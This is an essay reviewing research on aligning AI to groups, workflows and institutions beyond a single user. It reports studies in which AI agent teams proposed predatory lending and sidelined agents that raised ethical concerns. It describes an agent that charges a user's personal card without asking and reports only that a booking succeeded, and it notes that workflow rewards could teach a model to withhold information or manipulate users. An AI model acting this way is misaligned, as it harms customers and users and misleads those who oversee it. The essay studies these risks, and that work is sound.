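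Employers adapted by relying more on freelancers' reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and hearing back from an employer rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but they had less than five months of data after the launch and call this result preliminary. Reputation may also be a poor substitute. It favors people who already have a record on the site, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers can see about a freelancer, apart from the proposal and the price, explains only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

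AI can also make applications more informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and startup investing. When applicants had access to ChatGPT, employers and investors judged them 4 to 9 percent less accurately overall, but judged those from non-English-speaking countries more accurately. Perhaps awkward English had obscured differences in those applicants' abilities.

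Galdin and Silbert suggest that the effect depends on why people write. Easy writing hides the differences between applicants when they are competing to persuade, but it can help everyone when people want to inform. In a less crowded market, a freelancer might use AI to explain what kind of work suits her, and an employer might use it to describe a job more fully. There is little evidence for this so far. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton in which AI help with job posts led to more posts but not to more matches.

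### A parallel among AI agents

Something similar can happen when the members of the group are AI models. In a 2026 study published by Anthropic, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles. In all 12, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. A team running the same model proposed seeking customers in low-income areas and selling them loans that refinanced automatically. Agents with narrow jobs often did them without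 considering the whole plan, and some ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns or left those agents out of later discussions. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers stress that not every AI team is less ethical than a single agent. Their results do show that testing each agent alone is not enough to predict how a team will behave.

### Markets and law, or alignment?

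An economist might accept all this evidence and still say that most of it has nothing to do with alignment. Each applicant's assistant wrote a good letter for the person it served. Applicants have long paid other people to improve their letters, and a bad collective result doesn't mean that any one assistant is defective. An assistant that deliberately wrote a worse letter to keep other people's letters informative would work against its user. On this view, employers should find better ways to choose applicants, and legislators should step in if employers can't. Employers on Freelancer.com did start to adapt within months. The remedies Galdin and Silbert propose are also changes to the market, such as better screening or short trial contracts.

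The critics can reply that a developer, unlike a carmaker, runs one system for many people at once and can often observe and change the combined result. Employers on Freelancer.com could not see which letters the site's AI tool had written, but the site recorded every use of the tool and could have told them. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that when recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. But if the site labeled the letters, employers might hold the label against people who had used the tool only to correct their English.

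This reply works best for similarity, because if preference training narrows the range of responses, the developer is partly responsible and can change the training. Researchers are also looking for other remedies. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines which design choices preserve variety across a population of users, and *Seeing the Hivemind* proposes an interface that shows people how close they are to the consensus.

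A defender of the one-user framing could add that a writer usually wants an original story, so an assistant that served her well would avoid the plot it had given everyone else. That is true, but she cannot tell from her own exchange what everyone else received. The developer can find out, at least for its own users.

The economist has the better case on competition. If one developer's assistant gave less help with job applications, applicants would switch to another, so the developer would face the same dilemma as the applicants. No developer sees the whole market either, because people can write a letter with one company's assistant and polish it with another's. A rule that binds every company, or a change in how employers hire, would avoid both problems.

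Developers can alter spillover more easily than they can observe it. Riedl and colleagues changed their assistant's style with a few hidden instructions, but to detect the effect they had to record people's conversations, which most people would not want a developer to do. A team of AI agents leaves a record of its messages, so its operator can check the whole team's behavior without listening to anyone's conversations. Treating such a team's failures as a matter for markets would make little sense, since they occur inside a system that someone has built and can test.

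Being able to change a collective result doesn't give a developer the right to do it. In the example of the ten plots, a developer could restore full variety by making the model suggest each plot equally often, but the average score would fall by about three-quarters of a point. Some writers would get a plot that most raters like less so that the group's stories would be more varied. Many of them might agree to this if asked, but a developer that did it quietly would be making the choice for them.

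## Proposals to align workflows, organizations and institutions

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to having a developer quietly decide for a whole group. These include rewarding a model for how a whole workflow turns out, building interfaces for groups, letting users take part in alignment while they work, and reforming the institutions around the model. Most of these proposals come from position papers, so the arguments are much more developed than the evidence.

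### Rewarding a workflow instead of a reply

In preference training, a score depends on one request and one response. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this score with a reward for what a person and an AI do together over time. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the review of shared assistants.) Their opening example is a programmer who relies on a coding assistant, gets some wrong suggestions, starts checking everything, and relaxes once the assistant proves reliable. The same suggestion helps her more at some points than at others.

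The developer would train the assistant to achieve

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*\big(x_t,\, a_t^{H},\, a_t^{AI};\, \tau_{<t}\big) \right]$$

- $\pi_\theta$ is the assistant. Here $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, not for anyone's values.
- $x_t$ is what both parties can observe at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps.
- $a_t^{H}$ and $a_t^{AI}$ are what the human and the AI do at that step.
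- $\tau$ is the whole history of their work, and $\tau_{<t}$ is the part before step $t$.
- $r^*$ is the reward for the step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the histories that might unfold.

Suppose the programmer asks for a function that sorts invoices by date. If the assistant writes it at once, she would rate the reply 8 out of 10, but it guesses the wrong date format and she spends the afternoon finding out, so the next step is worth only 1. If the assistant first asks which format she uses, the question is mildly annoying and worth 4, but the code that follows is worth 9. A rater who compared only the first replies would choose the immediate code, although asking first has the higher total over both steps, 13 to 9. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that a request for clarification may be less welcome at the time and still improve the work.

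They also define complementarity, which means that two collaborators achieve more together than either would alone:

$$r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) > \max\big(r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, \varnothing; \tau_{<t}),\; r^*(x_t, \varnothing, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\big)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that one party does nothing. This test is harder to pass than it looks. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people working with an AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone, unless someone had deliberately structured the collaboration.

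Whether a pair passes also depends on whose costs the reward includes. Take the programmer again, with made-up values for a change to her team's code:

| | Programmer alone | Assistant alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the change | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Value after review | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The pair passes when the reward counts only the value of the change (8 versus 5), but fails when the reward also counts the reviewer's time, because the programmer would then have done better alone.

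The formula permits either reward, since it does not specify whose benefit $r^*$ measures. But it has only two actors, one human and one AI, so the reviewer's comments could enter only as part of the context, much like an error message. To treat her as a participant, a designer would have to give her actions at every step. The collaborators would then no longer share one history, because she has not seen the programmer's conversation with the assistant, and someone would have to decide what the assistant may carry from one conversation into the other. The programmer may want speed while the reviewer wants small changes, so a designer using a single reward would also have to decide how much weight to give each of them. If complementarity requires the full group to beat every smaller one, testing it would take six comparisons for three collaborators and 254 for the manager, her six colleagues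 and their assistant.

Chen and colleagues draw on existing research and a two-day workshop held in September 2025, and did not train or test a model. The workshop brought together 70 people from 43 institutions, about half of them from machine learning and half from the social sciences. The barrier participants named most often was the lack of a theory of how people and AI systems work together. They also noted that companies hold many of the records of AI in real use, and that few studies follow people over long periods. Reinforcement learning, the obvious way to train on such a reward, needs a lot of data, and each data point here covers part of someone's working week.

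### Interfaces for groups

An easier approach is to keep the model unchanged and change how a group gives it instructions. After analyzing one person working with one AI, Terry and colleagues briefly consider what specification, process and evaluation alignment would mean for a team. They imagine people writing a specification together with the AI in real time. One member could combine everyone's wishes into a single request, or the AI could work with all of them at once and help them agree. Specification alignment would then include agreement among the people as well as with the AI. Afterwards, the AI could explain the result to each member in a way that suits their expertise.

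The manager's team could use such an interface to agree that "finished" means reviewed, and each colleague could then get the few lines that concern her. A ten-minute meeting of all seven would take 70 minutes of their combined time, less than the 90 that the six colleagues lost on a single report. A meeting about a one-off email would waste time. Terry et al. make a similar point about single users, who often do better to let the AI go ahead and correct it afterwards, provided that mistakes cause little harm or extra work.

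Terry and colleagues propose aligning the output of a particular task to the people doing it. They contrast this with pluralistic alignment, which tries to build one model that reflects the moral values of diverse people and cultures. They call that goal important but potentially intractable. Their proposal is more modest, but they only sketch it and offer no system or test.

Research on human teams suggests that a group interface might track what each member knows. Chen and colleagues cite classic studies in which groups focused on information everyone already had and neglected what only one member knew. Teams do better when they develop "transactive memory," a shared understanding of who knows what. An assistant that tracked this could have asked the engineer who ran the database migrations which one the manager meant, before six people had to guess.

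*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) extends the framework over time. It keeps specification, process and evaluation, and adds adaptation (what an agent should carry forward from earlier tasks) and recalibration (how people revise their trust and habits as they learn what the agent can do). In its main example, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent treats permission to book as permission to choose who pays, charges the user's personal card, and reports only that the flight is booked.

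In a later version of the example, the user agrees to the workaround once, accepts it again for convenience, and ends up routinely lending money to the employer until the reimbursement arrives. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent should ask whether to switch back when the company account works again. This would protect a user who had forgotten, but it would not settle whether a company should expect its staff to advance the money. The example also leaves out the person in the finance department who processes the claims. Every example in the paper has one user and one agent, although the paper uses groupware research as background. It is a position paper and reports no evaluation.

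### Users who take part in alignment

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked users what they wanted, which neither of these group proposals did. The researchers want alignment to continue while people use a model, with users noticing and responding when its behavior conflicts with their values. Twelve academics from different disciplines, all of whom used language models in their research, kept "misalignment diaries" for two weeks, recording what they asked for, what went wrong and what they did about it. They then met in four workshops of about three hours each, where they discussed which values had been at risk, chose images for the relationship they wanted with the model, and sketched interfaces. One participant compared using the model to herding goats, because a few rogue answers can scatter the herd.

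Most of the diary entries describe ordinary breakdowns more than ethical violations. Models invented sources and called code "bulletproof" when it did not run. A request for publications on antislavery movements produced mostly American material. A more worrying entry came from a researcher planning a study of the lived experience of mental illness. The model criticized the researcher for leaving out people in the middle of a crisis.

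From the sketches, Arzberger and colleagues derive four roles that a user might take:

- A calibrator adjusts the model, for example with sliders that trade one value against another.
- A sensemaker tries to understand the model's slant, perhaps from a world map of where its answers come from.
- A boundary setter decides when not to use it.
- A community steward works on shared norms for using it.

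Only one of the four groups emphasized the steward's role, proposing a shared library of efficient prompts and a public monument showing the environmental impact of everyone's use. The other groups mostly imagined one person dealing with one model, even though the organizers had invited them to think beyond current chatbots. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the participants came from the researchers' networks and no one built or tested the interfaces. But it suggests that asking users to take part does not by itself bring in their colleagues, let alone people who never use the model.

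The approach also creates work for users. One participant spent longer correcting a model's drawing than it would have taken her to draw it herself, and another had no interest in learning to write better prompts. Arzberger and colleagues recognize that their approach could shift the labor of alignment onto users, and they say it should stay optional and should not relieve developers of responsibility. The staff who would not keep calendars for the meeting scheduler were also asked to do extra work, but here the person who does the work usually benefits from it.

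### Aligning institutions as well

The most ambitious proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), calls for simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator wants the wrong thing. In the paper's example, a person wants meaningful connection with others. A recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company that runs it counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level optimizes what it can measure, and the final target reflects little of what the person wanted.

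They blame the way each level represents values. A ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons for them, so someone who scrolls for hours because she enjoys it looks the same as someone who can't stop. Written principles such as "be helpful" can be interpreted in many ways. If a student asks for answers to a take-home exam, giving the answers, refusing and explaining the concepts would each be helpful in some sense.

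"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes an alternative called a "thick model of value," a structured representation that limits what can count as a value and records how values relate to one another and to people's reasons. The paper compares it to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. One version treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and excludes anything she wants only as a means to something else. This would usually exclude wealth but not honesty.

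Edelman and colleagues describe one such procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a verdict, such as telling her not to do it because of what the Bible says, but on reflection said they cared about things like whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph of which values people consider wisest in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

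That result is encouraging on such a divisive question, but it measures approval of a procedure and does not show that a model trained on the winning values would treat the girl better. Being interviewed by a language model may also influence people's answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long dialogues it becomes hard to separate what users want from what a model has suggested to them.

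The five proposed applications are assistants that help people keep to their own values, agents that follow social norms, negotiation between agents, markets, and faster democratic regulation. The market proposal is the most concrete. An intermediary would represent thousands of customers, find out what they hope to get from a service, and negotiate a contract under which the supplier earns money when customers get it.

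Suppose a company can design its assistant either to encourage long conversations or to settle matters quickly. Advertisers pay the company 10 cents for each hour of use. The intermediary would instead pay it $5 for each member who, at the end of the month, had achieved what she said she wanted.

| | Long conversations | Quick answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use per member each month | 30 | 10 |
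| Members who achieve their aim | 20% | 50% |
| Monthly income per member, paid by the hour | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Monthly income per member, paid by results | $1.00 | $2.50 |

With payment by results, the company earns more from the design that serves its customers better, even if the developers are no more virtuous than before. The contract aligns the company's incentive with the values of the intermediary's members.

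The numbers are invented, and Edelman and colleagues have no real ones. They describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also list hard questions about the intermediary, including how to measure a flourishing life without inviting manipulation, and ask how a contract could account for a person's well-being depending on her community's. This last question is important to the critique because an assistant's customer in a workplace is usually the employer, not the colleagues who read the status report it wrote.

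### The case for loyalty to one user

The strongest moral argument for the one-user framing is that employers have the purchasing power, and an assistant aligned to an organization may act against the worker who uses it. It could answer her question about overtime in the way that costs the company least, or tell her supervisor that she takes longer over reports than her colleagues do. The people who speak for an organization are mostly those who already control it, so widening alignment from the user to the organization can easily transfer power from the user to her boss.

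Chen and colleagues discuss a related risk of rewarding workflows. A system rewarded for later results may learn to shape the user's beliefs in ways she never agreed to. For example, it might withhold information, or overstate its uncertainty so that a programmer checks her code more carefully. Penalizing the system for the reviewer's time could make this worse, because the easiest way to reduce that time is to persuade the programmer that her change needs no review. Chen and colleagues reply that such risks are a reason to study these systems. That is a fair argument for research, but it might not reassure a worker whose employer has already bought such a system.

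Some professional duties are one-sided on purpose. A lawyer who defends a tenant against eviction doesn't weigh the landlord's interests against her client's, and the tenant can speak frankly because he knows this. This works partly because the landlord can have a lawyer too, a judge decides between them, and neither lawyer may mislead the court. The recipients of a status report have no such protection, since nobody represents them when the manager and her assistant settle on two pages. The analogy therefore supports loyalty to the user most strongly where other people have someone representing them, or where the user is the weaker party.

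Narrow targets also have a practical advantage, because a developer can test whether an assistant stayed within a list of approved actions far more easily than whether it left a team better off. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is skeptical of alignment in general but accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But being easy to test doesn't make a target the right one, even if it can be measured as precisely as mine managers could measure the yards a cutterman cut.

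### An employee who wants to report her manager

A warehouse worker believes her manager is signing off on forklift inspections that nobody has done. She asks the company's AI assistant how to report him. Other people have a stake in the answer, including the drivers, who may be in danger, and the manager, who may be innocent.

| | Loyal to the employee | Loyal to the company | Loyal to others affected |
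|---|---|---|---|
| Where should she report? | Explain internal and outside channels, with the risks of each | Send her to the company hotline | Choose whichever channel gets the forklifts checked soonest |
| Who should learn that she asked? | Nobody, unless she agrees | Perhaps the compliance office | The drivers may want someone to act now, with or without her consent |
| What should the complaint contain? | The strongest accurate case, and nothing that exposes her needlessly | Facts that the company can investigate | What she saw, kept apart from what she suspects, so that the manager gets a fair hearing |

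An assistant loyal to her would also warn her at the start if her employer can read the conversation. It might suggest that she talk to a union or a lawyer, because legal protection for whistleblowers can depend on what they report and to whom.

The company's interest is less clear than its column suggests. Its directors would probably rather learn about the forklifts now than after an accident, but its lawyers may hope that no outside inspector finds out. If the manager administers his team's assistant, loyalty to the organization could in practice mean loyalty to the man she is accusing. A rule that ranked users by seniority would have the same effect.

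The three loyalties still have a lot in common. None gives the assistant a good reason to help her exaggerate, and all allow it to mention the hotline. They conflict mainly over outside channels and confidentiality. The employee has the best claim on confidentiality, even if one cares more about the drivers, because workers who learned that the assistant passed on such questions would stop asking them, and then nobody would hear about the forklifts.

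Her claim is weaker over the content of the complaint. If she wanted to add a missed inspection she had not witnessed, the assistant should refuse, because the manager could lose his job and is not there to object. If she mentioned that a forklift's brakes had failed that morning, it should urge her to warn the drivers first. The right answer to "aligned to whom?" can therefore change within one conversation, and an assistant that always put the same party first would get part of this conversation wrong.

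Several of the proposals fit this case poorly. She and her manager can hardly draft the request together in a group interface, and a workflow reward that counted the hours a team lost to investigations would train the assistant to discourage complaints. Institutional reform would work much better. If the company had a hotline that her manager's superiors did not control and that reliably protected callers, the employee, the directors and the drivers would all have reason to want the assistant to refer her to it. The hotline would remove most of the conflict without any change to the model.

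### Who defines the group's reward?

To train or test a model for a group's benefit, someone has to say what counts as a good result for the group. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose using principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for a single correct set of values, but he objects that it just replaces the problem of defining a good result with the problem of defining a fair process.

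Moral Graph Elicitation illustrates his point. Before the first interview, its designers had to decide what would count as a value, which cases to ask about, and how to choose the winning value. They chose the value people consider wisest rather than the one most people hold. Participants could approve or disapprove of the outcome, but they did not make these decisions.

A defender of group alignment can reply that training for one user involves the same kind of decision, as when OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters and their instructions. Leaving the six colleagues out of a reward is also a decision, because it gives their time zero weight. On this view, developers already define rewards that affect groups and can only choose whether to do so deliberately.

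I think this answers the charge that group rewards are uniquely arbitrary, but one real difference remains.

When an assistant misjudges what the manager wants, she can see the result and correct it, but perhaps none of seven people could tell that it had misjudged what they want on balance.

Teams can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with small agreements. The manager's team doesn't need a theory of its collective good to agree that a report should never call unreviewed work "finished." A developer or an employer could turn that rule into an instruction and test it as easily as a word limit. Many of the burdens on recipients could be handled this way, since hardly anyone would defend them once people noticed them. Small agreements don't help when people's interests really conflict, as the warehouse worker's and her manager's do.

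### When "alignment" covers everything

If "alignment" applies to models, workflows, companies and markets, the term may no longer help anyone decide how to train a model. Großmann argues that if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, it becomes an untestable catch-all explanation for failure. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have been aligned. If Transformers later caused severe harm, anyone judging by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned, but its developers could not have used that judgment in 2000.

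Some advocates of broader alignment share this worry. Edelman and colleagues warn that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that offers developers little concrete guidance. Arzberger and colleagues complain that "misalignment" is often an "empty signifier," a word with rhetorical force but little definite meaning. Yet in their own diaries, they used a definition broad enough to include invented sources, a bias toward American history and an overconfident tone. An engineer would probably have to fix each of these problems differently.

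The best remedy, which Großmann himself recommends, is to fix the target in advance. A target can concern a whole team and still be precise, as the rule about "finished" is. Targets are vague when developers don't say what should be aligned, to whom, and how to check it, which can happen with a single user too. Thick models of value are meant to supply some of this precision, but so far they have helped researchers more with finding out what people value than with training models on it.

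Another objection is that making people and AI work well together is a matter of workflow design, not alignment. Chen and colleagues answer that a model's behavior affects what people pay attention to, when they check its work and what they delegate, so developers have to consider these effects in training. This answer applies to a model's habit of writing needlessly long code, but not to the market intermediary, which changes a contract and leaves the model to the company. It would be clearer to call that contract a market reform that might lead companies to train better models, and the case for it would be just as strong.

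Großmann's argument offers little support for limiting alignment to one user. He maintains that alignment does not carry over from parts to wholes. In his view, well-aligned assistants can still form a harmful group, and an aligned group can still do harm once it interacts with other groups and institutions. He wants developers and affected institutions to keep watching for such harm after release and to respond together, for instance when AI agents flood a public office with applications. He therefore agrees with Edelman and colleagues that institutions need to change, but they disagree about whether to call that change alignment. The name matters somewhat in practice, because a company that treats the warehouse hotline as alignment work may leave it to a training team that has no authority to set one up.
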